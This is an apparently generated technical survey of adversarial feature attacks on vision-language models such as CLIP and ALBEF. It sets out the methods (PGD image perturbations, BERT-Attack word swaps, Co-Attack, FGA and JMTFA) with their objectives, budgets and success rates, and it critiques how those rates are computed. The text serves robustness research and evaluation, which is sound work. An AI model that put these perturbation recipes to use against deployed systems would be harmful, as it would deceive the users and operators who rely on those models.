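# Adversarial feature attacks on vision-language models: success rates for image, text and joint perturbations, and the comparison with paraphrase

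## Vision-language models, feature attacks and how success is counted

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together. It can pick the caption that fits a photograph, judge whether a sentence about a picture is true, or answer a question about what the picture shows. The model turns the image and the text into vectors, long lists of numbers that researchers call features or embeddings, and computes its answer from them. An adversarial feature attack is a small change to the image, the text or both that shifts these vectors and is meant to make the model answer wrongly.

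Researchers report how well such attacks work as a success rate, roughly the share of cases in which the attack achieves its goal. These rates differ widely, partly because attackers may change the image, the text or both, and partly because researchers calculate the rates differently, for example by including different test cases in the denominator. Vision-language models also change their answers when someone rewords a question, with no attacker involved. Whether the rates of these changes can fairly be compared with attack success rates depends on how the attacks work and what the percentages count.

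### How a model combines an image and a text

The simplest design processes the image and the text separately and compares them only at the end. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model of this kind, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each outputs one vector. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs. It raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) for the N real pairs and lowers it for the N² − N other combinations of an image with a text. The trained model matches a picture to a caption by comparing their vectors. It has no layers in which the text could influence how it represents the image, or the other way round.

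Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Align before Fuse*, kept the separate encoders and added fusion layers on top. In their model, ALBEF, a 12-layer transformer divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each, and a 6-layer transformer does the same for words and pieces of words in the text. Six further layers combine the two by cross-attention, in which each layer updates the text vectors with a weighted mix of the image vectors. The weights, called attention scores, determine how much each patch contributes to each word's vector. Every part of ALBEF also computes a summary vector for its whole input, and the model bases several of its decisions on that vector alone.

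TCL has the same three parts. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) attacked it alongside ALBEF and CLIP in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, and their notation is useful in what follows. The image encoder maps an image $x_i$ to $e_i = E_i(x_i)$, the text encoder maps a text $x_t$ to $e_t = E_t(x_t)$, and the fusion layers, which CLIP lacks, combine the two into a joint representation $e_m = E_m(e_i, e_t)$.

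ViLT and VisualBERT combine image and text even more closely. *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (Guan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes both as putting the pieces of the image and the words of the text into a single sequence and passing it through one transformer, where every element can draw on every other. ViLT uses image patches, while VisualBERT uses image regions from a separate object detector. Because words and image pieces interact from the shared transformer's first layer, nearly every feature inside it mixes the two. The paper also covers LXMERT and VLE, which process image and text in separate streams and join them by cross-attention, which makes them more like ALBEF.

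### The tasks

In image-text retrieval, the model searches a large pool for the caption that matches a picture, or for the picture that matches a caption. The usual score is recall at k (R@1, R@5, R@10), the share of queries for which a correct match appears among the top k results. On the 1,000 test images of Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the larger version of ALBEF ranks a correct caption first for 95.9% of the pictures and the correct picture first for 85.6% of the captions. On the 5,000 test images of COCO, the figures are 77.6% and 60.7%.

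CLIP ranks only by the similarity of the two encoders' vectors. ALBEF uses that similarity to draw up a shortlist, then ranks the shortlist with a matching score from the fusion layers. An attacker who disturbs only ALBEF's encoders can therefore do damage, because a caption that drops off the shortlist never reaches the fusion layers.

Visual entailment is the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a picture. If a photograph shows a man asleep on a bench, "a man is resting" follows from it (entailment), "a man is running" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "the man missed his train" may or may not be true (neutral). ALBEF picks the correct label in 80.9% of cases on SNLI-VE, the standard test set, though Li and colleagues warn that its labels are noisy. The model's answer is computed from the summary vector of the fusion layers.

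In these experiments, visual question answering (VQA) mostly means choosing from a fixed list of answers. Guan and colleagues treat it as a choice among the 3,129 most frequent answers. ALBEF generates its answers as text, but only from a fixed list of 3,192. In Li and colleagues' comparison, ViLT reaches 70.9% accuracy on VQA, VisualBERT 70.8% and the larger ALBEF 75.8%, so about 24% to 29% of the answers are wrong before any attack.

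### Changing pixels

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined adversarial examples as inputs with a small but deliberately worst-case change, called the adversarial perturbation, that leads a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. Choosing the worst case makes many small changes add up. If a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results, an attacker can shift every pixel by a small amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The sum then grows by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight, so the same shift per pixel has a larger effect on an image with more pixels.

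A colour image of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368 values. With ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01 (a figure picked for illustration), the sum moves by about 139. Random noise of the same size would push some terms up and others down, so the changes would cancel out on average. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. Their attack based on this assumption produced an error rate of 89.4% in a network that reads handwritten digits, though with a far larger ε of 0.25.

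Image perturbation budgets are written as fractions of 255 because an ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight steps. Text budgets are counted in words.

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed is the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

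L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label y, and θ stands for the model's weights. The gradient contains one entry per pixel value, which indicates whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry. The attacker then shifts all pixels at once, each by the full ε. To steer the model toward a chosen wrong answer, the attacker computes the loss for that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which is the form that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives. The same paper stresses that the method is fast but does not look for the smallest change that would work.

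Most later work takes many small steps instead of a single large one. The standard recipe is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here α is the step size, S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. After four upward steps the value is 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that values must also stay between 0 and 255, or the result is no longer an image. The attacker recomputes the gradient after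 every step, so the perturbation can change direction where a single step would have overshot.

Mądry and colleagues examined how close PGD comes to the worst that a budget permits. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and very small photographs, and it may not extend to vision-language models. It is therefore safer to treat a PGD success rate as a lower bound on how many answers can go wrong within the budget.

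### Changing words

None of this applies directly to text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel value can. The model represents words as vectors, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those vectors, but a step along that gradient usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker therefore has to search among real words, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the length of the text.

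The search that most vision-language studies borrow comes from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK* (a different Li from the one behind ALBEF). It relies on BERT, a language model whose training consists largely of guessing blanked-out words. The attacker first finds out which words matter. For each word in the sentence S, the attacker blanks it out and notes how far the victim model's score for the correct answer falls:

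$$I_w = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus w})$$

The attacker ranks the words by the size of the drop, largest first. BERT then reads the original sentence and suggests a few plausible words for each position. The attacker leaves the word in place at this stage, because if "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", BERT would suggest "dog" as readily as "cat". The attacker tries the suggestions for the top word in turn and stops if one changes the victim's answer. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the most damaging suggestion and moves on to the next word. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues also use a dictionary to filter out antonyms, since BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms and "good" fits most sentences where "bad" does.

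On IMDB film reviews, BERT-Attack reduced a text classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using an average of 454 queries to the classifier per review. Attacks on short texts have to change a larger share of the words. In SNLI, a test of inference between sentences, the attacked hypotheses average eight words, and BERT-Attack changed 12.4% of the words, or about one per sentence. Captions and questions about images are also short, so even an attack limited to one word can change a large share of the text.

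Word substitution of this kind differs from paraphrase. BERT-Attack replaces one or a few words with others that fit the sentence, chosen because they worsen the model's performance, whereas a paraphrase rewords a whole phrase or sentence to keep its meaning. Guan and colleagues also list the two separately, as word-level and sentence-level perturbations.

### Aiming at features instead of answers

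So far the attacker has worked on the answer: raise the loss for the correct label, or lower the score for it. A feature attack states its objective over the vectors inside the model. Zhang and colleagues start from the ordinary image attack, which maximizes a classification loss $L_c(C(x_i'), y)$, where C is the classifier and y the correct label. They then replace that loss with

$$L\left(E_i(x_i'), E_i(x_i)\right)$$

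which measures how far the image encoder's output for the altered picture has moved from its output for the original. (They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) PGD works as before with this new objective. One technical wrinkle is that at the very start the two pictures are identical, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attacker has to begin from a slightly displaced image.

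The formula does not include the label y. Zhang and colleagues wanted an attack that works without labels because retrieval has no class labels for an attacker to use. It also means that one altered image could spoil several tasks at once, since they all use the same vectors. But a large shift in an image's features may not change the answer, because the shift can be in a direction that doesn't matter to the task, and the success rate counts only changes in the output.

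Feature attacks predate vision-language models. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a targeted version for image networks. The attacker picks a layer and a target vector, typically the features of another image, then alters the original image to reduce the Euclidean distance between its features at that layer and the target. The altered image still looks like the original to a person, but the network represents it at that layer much like the other image.

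An attacker can target several parts of a vision-language model, including the image features, as in the formula above. For the text features, Zhang and colleagues keep the BERT-Attack search but look for the substitution that moves the text encoder's output furthest, maximizing $\lVert E_t(x_t') - E_t(x_t) \rVert$. If the model has fusion layers, the attacker can replace either encoder with $E_m$ in the formula and try to move the joint representation by changing the image, the text or both. In each case, the attacker can target either the summary vector or the full set of vectors for all patches or words. Attacks can also target attention scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes attacks that draw a model's attention to misleading parts of the input or away from useful ones. The joint attack of Guan and colleagues uses attention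 to decide which patches and words to disturb, but it weights those scores by gradients from the model's output, so feature attacks and answer attacks overlap somewhat.

The gradient methods all need the model's weights, which makes them white-box attacks. An attacker without the weights can query the model and observe its outputs, as BERT-Attack does, or compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it carries over. In the second approach, called a transfer attack, the model used to compute the perturbation is the surrogate and the model under test is the victim. In earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues, a type of digit classifier misread 89.4% of the images made against it, but only 40.9% of those made against a second network that they had trained to resist attack.

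Feature attacks can blur the distinction between having a model's weights and not having them. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) notes that many large vision-language models use CLIP's image encoders, and Radford and colleagues publicly released CLIP's weights. An attacker may therefore lack the full weights of a chat model that uses such an encoder but still have the weights of its image encoder, or of a closely related one.

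### What a success rate counts

Guan and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) most clearly, as the share of the model's originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. They separately report accuracy under attack, which is the share of the whole test set that the model still gets right.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 image-question pairs correctly, and an attack flips 400 of those to wrong answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is 400/700, or 57.1%. The model still answers 300 pairs correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 30%, a drop of 40 percentage points. A better model might start with 900 correct answers and lose 600.

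| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 700 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Correct answers that the attack flips | 400 | 600 |
| Attack success rate | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy under attack | 30% | 30% |
| Drop in accuracy | 40 points | 60 points |
| Share wrong after the attack | 70% | 70% |

The two models are equally inaccurate under attack, but model B looks more fragile by ASR because it had more correct answers to lose. The table assumes that the attack doesn't correct any wrong answers. The last row is included because some papers come close to using it as the success rate. Li and colleagues call the success rate in BERT-Attack the "counter-part" of accuracy after the attack. Read literally, this means 100% minus that accuracy, which would credit the attacker with mistakes the model was already making. For their film reviews, the literal reading gives 88.6%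 and the definition of Guan and colleagues gives 87.5%. The difference is much larger for a VQA model that starts at 70% accuracy, where the literal reading gives 70% and the other definition gives 57.1%.

In retrieval, whether an attack succeeds depends on the cut-off, since a query can succeed at R@10 and fail at R@1. An attacker can make a query fail at R@1 by getting one wrong caption ranked above all the correct ones, but failure at R@10 requires pushing every correct caption out of the top ten. Zhang and colleagues report success rates at each of the three cut-offs without giving a formula, so it is unclear whether the denominator is all queries or only those that succeeded before the attack.

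The success rate also depends on the perturbation budget, which varies widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues allow a change of 2/255 per pixel value, ten PGD steps and one replaced word. Guan and colleagues go up to 8/255 (14/255 for VLE), forty steps and three words, so a higher rate in their newer paper may be due as much to the larger budget as to the method. The choice of test cases can also matter. For visual entailment, Zhang and colleagues keep only the pairs whose correct answer is "entailment", so their rates exclude neutral and contradictory pairs. Some studies discard altered texts that score too low on similarity to the original, which tends to lower the success rate. Guan and colleagues report the best attack performance they achieved, which raises it.

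The definition of success also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose in advance. In a VQA task with 3,129 possible answers, one of them correct, 3,128 answers count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. A targeted attack is therefore much stronger than an untargeted attack with the same success rate.

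An attack's measured success rate also depends on how answers are judged to be wrong. When a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, a program can compare its output with the label. Exact comparison is less reliable for free text. If the reference answer is "sofa" and the model writes "a couch by the window" after the attack, exact comparison counts the attack as a success, but a human reader would not. Researchers therefore have to use people, keyword rules or another language model to judge free-text answers, and the same outputs can produce a different success rate under each method.

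## Experiments with full access to retrieval and entailment models

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve attacks, combining three choices of what to change with four choices of which features to push away from their original values. The attacker could change the image, the text or both. The targeted features were the encoders' summary vectors, all of the encoders' vectors, the fusion layers' summary vector, or all of the fusion layers' vectors. According to the researchers, nobody had analysed vision-language models this systematically before.

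Zhang and colleagues had full access to ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP. CLIP-ViT has the same type of image transformer as ALBEF, while CLIP-CNN has a convolutional network, an older design that slides small filters across the picture. Each CLIP encoder outputs one vector, which the researchers count as a summary vector, so only three of the twelve attacks apply to CLIP.

The image attacks use PGD with the Kullback-Leibler objective and a budget of 2/255, and the text attacks replace one word. To change both inputs, Zhang and colleagues at first simply ran the two attacks separately and put the results together, which is called the independent joint attack below. These are the success rates they reported for finding a caption for each of the 1,000 Flickr30K test images, at R@1:

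| Features under attack | Text changed | Image changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, encoder summary vectors | 10.1 | 48.7 | 64.8 |
| ALBEF, all encoder vectors | 7.3 | 59.2 | 66.4 |
| ALBEF, fused summary vector | 13.7 | 20.5 | 35.9 |
| ALBEF, all fused vectors | 7.7 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
| CLIP-ViT, encoder outputs | 19.6 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| CLIP-CNN, encoder outputs | 18.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 |

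In every row, changing both inputs does more damage than changing either one alone. The same is true of every result for MSCOCO, visual entailment and visual grounding (finding the part of a picture that a phrase refers to). In retrieval, most of the damage comes from the image. When the target is all of ALBEF's encoder vectors, the image attack alone achieves 59.2 points, and altering a word as well adds 7.2.

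When the target is ALBEF's encoder summary vectors, however, the text attack scores slightly higher than the image attack on entailment (26.65 against 25.52) and about twice as high on the grounding validation set (10.45 against 5.31).

### What the retrieval percentages measure

Zhang and colleagues give no formula for their retrieval success rate, but later papers contain enough numbers to infer it. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Zheng, Jiang and Deng, 2024) repeated the attacks on CLIP-ViT and reported the recall that remained. Without an attack, the model ranks a correct caption first for 81.5% of the Flickr30K images. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also repeated the attacks, with the same budgets, but reported success rates. The last row of the comparison is Co-Attack, a coordinated joint attack that Zhang and colleagues also proposed.

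| Attack on CLIP-ViT | R@1 left (Zheng) | Drop from 81.5 | Success rate (Zhang) | Success rate (Lu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 61.8 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 28.34 |
| Image | 25.6 | 55.9 | 56.2 | 70.92 |
| Both, independently | 17.2 | 64.3 | 64.0 | 79.75 |
| Co-Attack | 7.3 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 93.25 |

The drop in recall matches the success rate that Zhang and colleagues report to within half a point in every row. It also matches for ALBEF, where the text attack on the encoder summary vector lowers recall from 95.9% to 85.8%, exactly the 10.1 points in their grid. Their "attack success rate" for retrieval is therefore almost certainly the drop in recall, in percentage points of all queries.

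Lu and colleagues use a different denominator, the number of initially correct cases, as Guan and colleagues do. CLIP-ViT starts with 815 correct images out of 1,000, and their four rates correspond to 231, 578, 650 and 760 of those 815. The evaluation commands in *The official repository for Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA)* fit this reading, since they load a file of the original rankings. The two scales differ most for text attacks, probably because some substitutions correct a wrong ranking, which reduces the drop in recall but not the share of correct cases lost.

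A drop in recall can't exceed the model's starting recall, so this measure makes some strong attacks look weak. CLIP-ViT finds the MSCOCO image that matches a caption at R@1 only 33.02% of the time, so Co-Attack's reported rate of 32.31 on this task leaves a recall of only about 0.7%. The same limit explains why the rate rises to 64.67 at R@10, which is harder to attack but where the model starts with 68.4% recall.

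The choice of scale also affects a conclusion about model design. Zhang and colleagues found similar rates for ALBEF and CLIP-ViT and concluded that their different training objectives make no significant difference to robustness. Under the independent joint attack on summary vectors, the drops are indeed 64.8 and 64.0 points. But ALBEF started with 95.9% recall and CLIP-ViT with 81.5%. Measured as shares of initially correct cases, Lu and colleagues got 65.69% for ALBEF and 79.75% for CLIP-ViT, which is a sizeable gap. (It doesn't show that the training objective is the cause, as the two models differ in other ways.)

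*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses a third convention. It counts an attack as a success whenever an image's correct caption is missing from the top results, whether or not the model found it before the attack, and does the same for captions. By that definition, CLIP-ViT's text-to-image retrieval on MSCOCO would show a 67% success rate with no attack. The paper reports 99.43% for this task at R@1 when only the image is attacked, a figure that includes any searches that would have failed anyway.

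### Summary vectors and full sets of vectors

In the grid, targeting the summary vector makes text attacks more successful but image attacks less so. On ALBEF's encoders, it raises the text attack's success rate from 7.3 to 10.1 and lowers the image attack's from 59.2 to 48.7.

For text, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the summary vector representing the whole sentence. The one-word limit probably makes the difference larger. If the attacker measures the change across all word vectors, a substitution can score well by moving the replaced word's vector a long way while leaving the sentence's meaning mostly intact. The summary vector is likely to move far only if the model encodes a different meaning for the sentence as a whole.

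For images, they point to earlier work on vision transformers, in which replacing the summary vector with a plain average over the patches made almost no difference to accuracy or robustness. The patches evidently hold most of the information the model uses. ALBEF's design may be another reason, because its fusion layers draw on the vectors of all patches, and an attack on the image's summary vector may leave much of their input unchanged. The text's summary vector has a more direct influence because the fusion layers turn it, step by step, into the fused summary vector from which ALBEF computes its matching score.

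In retrieval, the image attack on ALBEF is least effective when it targets the fused summary vector, scoring 20.5. ALBEF shortlists captions using the encoder vectors, which an attack on the fused vector won't necessarily disturb. Entailment involves no shortlist, and there the image attack scores higher on the fused summary vector (39.51) than on the encoder's (25.52). With both image and text changed, Zhang and colleagues report 52.72 for all fused vectors and 39.53 for all encoder vectors. The best target thus depends on which vectors the task uses to produce its answer.

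Entailment on TCL is an exception to the rule about images. The image attack scores 29.78 when it targets the encoder's summary vector and only 18.98 when it targets all of the encoder's vectors, although the paper states that the full set is the stronger target for this task too. TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF but different training objectives, so the rule can't follow from the architecture alone.

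### Co-Attack

An independent joint attack chooses the image and text perturbations separately, so one can undermine the other. In an entailment example from Zhang and colleagues, altering only the image changes ALBEF's answer from entailment to contradiction, but the attack fails when the text is also altered independently. Their solution, Co-Attack, alters the text first and then chooses the image perturbation based on the altered text.

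The text comes first because a search among real words is hard to combine with a complicated objective, whereas pixels can adapt to almost any objective that has a gradient. For a model with fusion layers, the attacker looks for the word substitution that moves the joint representation furthest while the image is still the original. The attacker then keeps that altered text $x_t'$ fixed and uses PGD to find the image $x_i'$ that maximizes

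$$L\left(E_m(x_i', x_t'), E_m(x_i, x_t')\right) + \alpha_1 L\left(E_m(x_i', x_t'), E_m(x_i, x_t)\right)$$

where $E_m(x_i, x_t)$ is short for the joint representation of image $x_i$ and text $x_t$. The first term measures how far the new image moves the representation once the altered text is in place. The second measures how far the altered pair has ended up from the original pair. Suppose the word substitution moves the representation three units to the right and the image then moves it four units to the left. The first term registers a move of four, but the pair is only one unit from where it started. The second term rewards an image that continues in the direction of the text instead.

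CLIP has no joint representation, so the attacker first alters the text to move its own vector and then maximizes

$$L\left(E_i(x_i'), E_i(x_i)\right) + \alpha_2 L\left(E_i(x_i'), E_t(x_t')\right)$$

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) describes the same two parts, one that pushes the new image vector away from the old one and another that pushes it away from the vector of the altered caption. Zhang and colleagues set both α values to 3. In their tests, the attack became stronger as soon as α rose above 0, and its strength changed little for α between 1 and 5, so the gain doesn't depend on careful tuning.

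CLIP ranks captions by how similar their vectors are to the image's, and the second term for CLIP is close to this rule. This may be why Co-Attack helps so much against CLIP. On Flickr30K, it increases the drop in image-to-text recall from 64.0 to 73.8 points at R@1 and from 52.9 to 74.9 points at R@10. By Lu and colleagues' measure, the share of initially correct cases lost at R@1 rises from 79.75% to 93.25%.

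### Does Co-Attack beat every baseline?

Zhang and colleagues write that Co-Attack outperforms all the baseline attacks. Their CLIP-ViT results support this on both datasets, in both search directions and at all three cut-offs.

On ALBEF, at least one baseline beats Co-Attack in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset, search direction and cut-off. On MSCOCO, the independent joint attack lowers image-to-text R@1 by 60.54 points, compared with 58.84 for Co-Attack, and it also does better at R@5 and R@10. On Flickr30K, SSAP-SI, an image-only baseline that computes gradients over five scaled copies of the image, beats Co-Attack at R@5 and R@10 in both search directions.

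The baselines also omit a stronger attack that the paper tested. Zhang and colleagues used the independent joint attack on all fused vectors, which they called the strongest setting they had found. On MSCOCO, however, the same attack on all encoder vectors lowers R@1 by 65.02 points, over six points more than Co-Attack does.

The fairest comparison with SSAP-SI adds the scaled copies to Co-Attack too, so that both attacks use the same improvement. Co-Attack then ranks first in all twelve combinations. It leads SSAP-SI at image-to-text R@1 by 2.0 points on Flickr30K and 7.8 on MSCOCO, which is decent evidence that a coordinated word change makes a strong image attack more effective.

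SSAP, the plain version of the image-only baseline, also scores slightly higher than the independent joint attack on ALBEF with Flickr30K (66.1 against 65.7). This result looks less reliable because SSAP appears to be the same attack as the grid's image attack on all fused vectors. Their MSCOCO figures are identical, but the grid's Flickr30K figure is 60.0.

Replications by other researchers give mixed results for models with fusion layers. Lu and colleagues measured a large gain on ALBEF, from 65.69% with the independent joint attack to 77.16% with Co-Attack. On TCL, however, they measured 84.72% with the independent attack and only 77.94% with Co-Attack. Zheng and colleagues, who attacked only ALBEF's encoders, found practically no difference on Flickr30K, where image-to-text R@1 fell to 31.6% under the independent attack and 32.5% under Co-Attack. Co-Attack's advantage on CLIP has been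 replicated, but on fused models it depends on the model and probably on which features the attacker targets.

On entailment, Co-Attack wins by a smaller margin than a comparison with the independent joint attack suggests:

| Attack on entailment | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Image only (SSAP) | 77.30 | 72.47 |
| Both, independently | 70.57 | 66.46 |
| Co-Attack | 79.27 | 76.43 |

Adding an independently chosen word to SSAP, which perturbs only the image, lowers the success rate by six to seven points. Co-Attack, which perturbs both image and text, outperforms SSAP by two points on ALBEF and four on TCL. Its lead over the other joint attack is about nine or ten points, but an attacker could get most of that gain by perturbing only the image.

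These rates are also much higher than those in the grid, where the best joint attack on ALBEF reached 52.72, because Zhang and colleagues changed the objective. For this comparison, all the attacks target the model's output scores for the three possible answers, so they are answer attacks rather than feature attacks. The best image attack on ALBEF's features scored 42.28 in the grid, while SSAP scores 77.30 here, so targeting the answer made far more difference than perturbing a second input did.

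The entailment rates have no stated denominator either. Zheng and colleagues kept pairs with all three labels, so their figures don't show which denominator was used. If the rates are again drops in accuracy, a drop of 79.27 points would leave ALBEF's accuracy near zero, since its accuracy across all three labels is about 80% before the attack.

### Steering the image with text features

Pushing features away from where they started is a vague instruction, since the shift may leave the right caption on top. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed the Feature Guidance Attack (FGA), which uses the features of texts to tell the image vector where to go. For each image the attacker maximizes

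$$L_{gui} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{\exp\left(E(x') \cdot \omega_{y_i}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp\left(E(x') \cdot \omega_j\right)}$$

The vectors $\omega_1$ to $\omega_m$ are the text features of m captions, and $y_1$ to $y_n$ mark the n captions that match the image. The dot product measures how similar the image vector is to a caption's vector. The fraction turns these similarities into shares that add up to 1, and the loss grows as the share of the matching captions shrinks.

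The gradient of this loss pushes the image vector away from the matching captions and pulls it towards the others, in proportion to their shares. Suppose the correct caption has a similarity of 2 and two others have similarities of 1 and 0. The shares are then about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the pull towards the second caption is nearly three times as strong as towards the third. The image vector tends to move to the closest wrong caption, which is usually the easiest mistake to cause. Zheng and colleagues checked this by having CLIP sort small photographs into ten categories. After the attack, the model mostly chose the category it had previously ranked second.

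On CLIP-ViT with Flickr30K, FGA wipes out image-to-text retrieval completely without changing any text:

| Attack | Inputs changed | Texts that guide the image | R@1 left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 81.5 |
| Feature deviation | image | none | 25.6 |
| FGA | image | 80 category names from MSCOCO | 16.6 |
| FGA | image | 1,000 category names from ImageNet | 11.5 |
| Co-Attack | both | the altered caption | 7.3 |
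| FGA | image | all test captions | 0.0 |

Much of the advantage in the last row comes from the attacker having every caption in the test set and knowing which ones match which picture. In the rows with category names, the attacker has only generic sentences such as "There is a dog in this photo" and moves the image's features away from the five that CLIP scores as most similar to the image. With only these sentences, FGA still beats ordinary feature deviation by a wide margin but does worse than Co-Attack.

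Knowing all the correct captions matters because each picture has about five, and ranking any one of them first counts as a correct retrieval. Co-Attack uses a single image-caption pair. Lu and colleagues' attack pushes the image away from all of its captions together and also changes a word in the text. With the same 2/255 image perturbation and one-word change, it makes the four models fail on 97.24% to 99.24% of the cases they initially got right at image-to-text R@1.

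FGA works almost as well on ALBEF, where Zheng and colleagues attacked only the encoders. R@1 falls from 95.9% to 0.7% on Flickr30K and from 77.58% to 0.32% on MSCOCO, presumably because the correct captions drop off the shortlist.

For entailment, Zheng and colleagues replaced the captions with the weights of ALBEF's final layer, one vector for each of the three answers, and used the correct answer as the label. These choices make the formula essentially the ordinary classification loss, so the result is best read as another answer attack, even though the paper describes it in terms of features. Accuracy falls from 79.91% to 5.66% when only the image changes and to 2.78% when one word changes as well. It falls to 19.36% under Co-Attack, 38.42% under the independent joint attack, and 42.72% under image deviation alone. As in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an image attack aimed at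 the answer has most of the effect of a joint attack.

Guidance helps less in visual grounding than in some other tasks. On the validation set, FGA lowers ALBEF's accuracy from 58.44% to 36.54%, and Co-Attack lowers it to 36.61%. Here FGA lowers ALBEF's score for how well the image and the phrase match. ALBEF locates the object from a heat map derived from that score, so the attack affects the location only indirectly.

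Zheng and colleagues also varied the pixel budget and the number of steps on BEiT-3, a newer fused model whose R@1 on Flickr30K is 96.3% before any attack. A single step at 2/255 lowers R@1 to 27.3%, and raising the budget to 16/255 lowers it only to 15.2%. Three steps at 2/255 lower it to 1.1%, and ten steps at 1/255 lower it to 1.0%. Attacks with the same pixel budget can therefore differ greatly in strength if one takes more steps.

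More recent retrieval studies often use a perturbation budget of 8/255. With that budget, *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) lists R@1 success rates of roughly 89% to 98% for Co-Attack on MSCOCO when the perturbation is computed on the model under attack. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) also uses 8/255 and moves Co-Attack to its supplement as an earlier method. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reports success rates of nearly 100% with full access, and exactly 100% on CLIP-ViT for both datasets and both search directions. Because these rates are so close to 100%, it is hard to distinguish new attacks by their full-access retrieval results.

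## Experiments with full access to question-answering models

Guan and colleagues published the most detailed full-access results for question answering. Their method, the Joint Multimodal Transformer Feature Attack (JMTFA), can change the image, the question or both. Like Co-Attack, it targets features, but the attacker first estimates which features the model's answer depends on.

The experiments tested attacks on ViLT, VisualBERT, LXMERT and VLE using 5,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard visual question-answering dataset. They also tested attacks on the first three models using 1,000 statements from VSR, a spatial reasoning test in which the model judges whether a statement such as "the keyboard is left of the phone" is true of a picture.

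### How JMTFA chooses what to disturb

The method starts from the model's attention scores. A high score doesn't prove that a patch matters to the answer, because the model may attend to it and make no use of it. Guan and colleagues therefore multiply each score by its gradient, which measures how much the model's score for the answer would change if the attention score rose slightly. They keep only the positive results:

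$$\bar{A} = \left(\nabla A \odot A\right)^+$$

A is the grid of attention scores in one layer, ∇A contains the gradients, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose three patches have attention scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 and gradients of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3. The products are 0.06, 0.10 and −0.15, and the last is set to zero. The second patch ranks highest although it has the lowest attention score.

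The attacker then multiplies these grids through the layers. A patch can influence the answer indirectly, by contributing to a word's vector in one layer that contributes to the summary vector in the next. If the two contributions are 0.5 and 0.4, the product, 0.2, measures the whole route. The calculation gives every patch and every word a relevance score. (Other researchers devised the technique to explain which inputs a transformer's answer rests on.)

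For the image, the relevance scores serve as weights in the loss. In simplified form, the attacker uses PGD to lower

$$\sum_k R_k \, f_k(x_i')$$

where $f_k$ is an internal feature of the altered image and $R_k$ is its relevance. This weakens the features that support the answer and gives trivial ones more influence. The weights are meant to keep the attacker from spending the pixel budget on changes that don't affect the answer, which can happen in Zhang and colleagues' attack.

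For the question, the relevance scores replace BERT-Attack's own word ranking. The rest of the search, including the antonym filter, is unchanged. It allows up to 48 substitutes per word and at most three replaced words. The altered question must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original.

The image attack can use features from any layer. Guan and colleagues compared early, middle and late layers and chose the last one. They argue that early layers preserve low-level detail and middle layers have too little effect on the output, while the last layer holds the meaning the model uses to compute its answer. They perturbed all the question's keywords throughout this comparison, so it doesn't show which layer is best for attacking the image alone.

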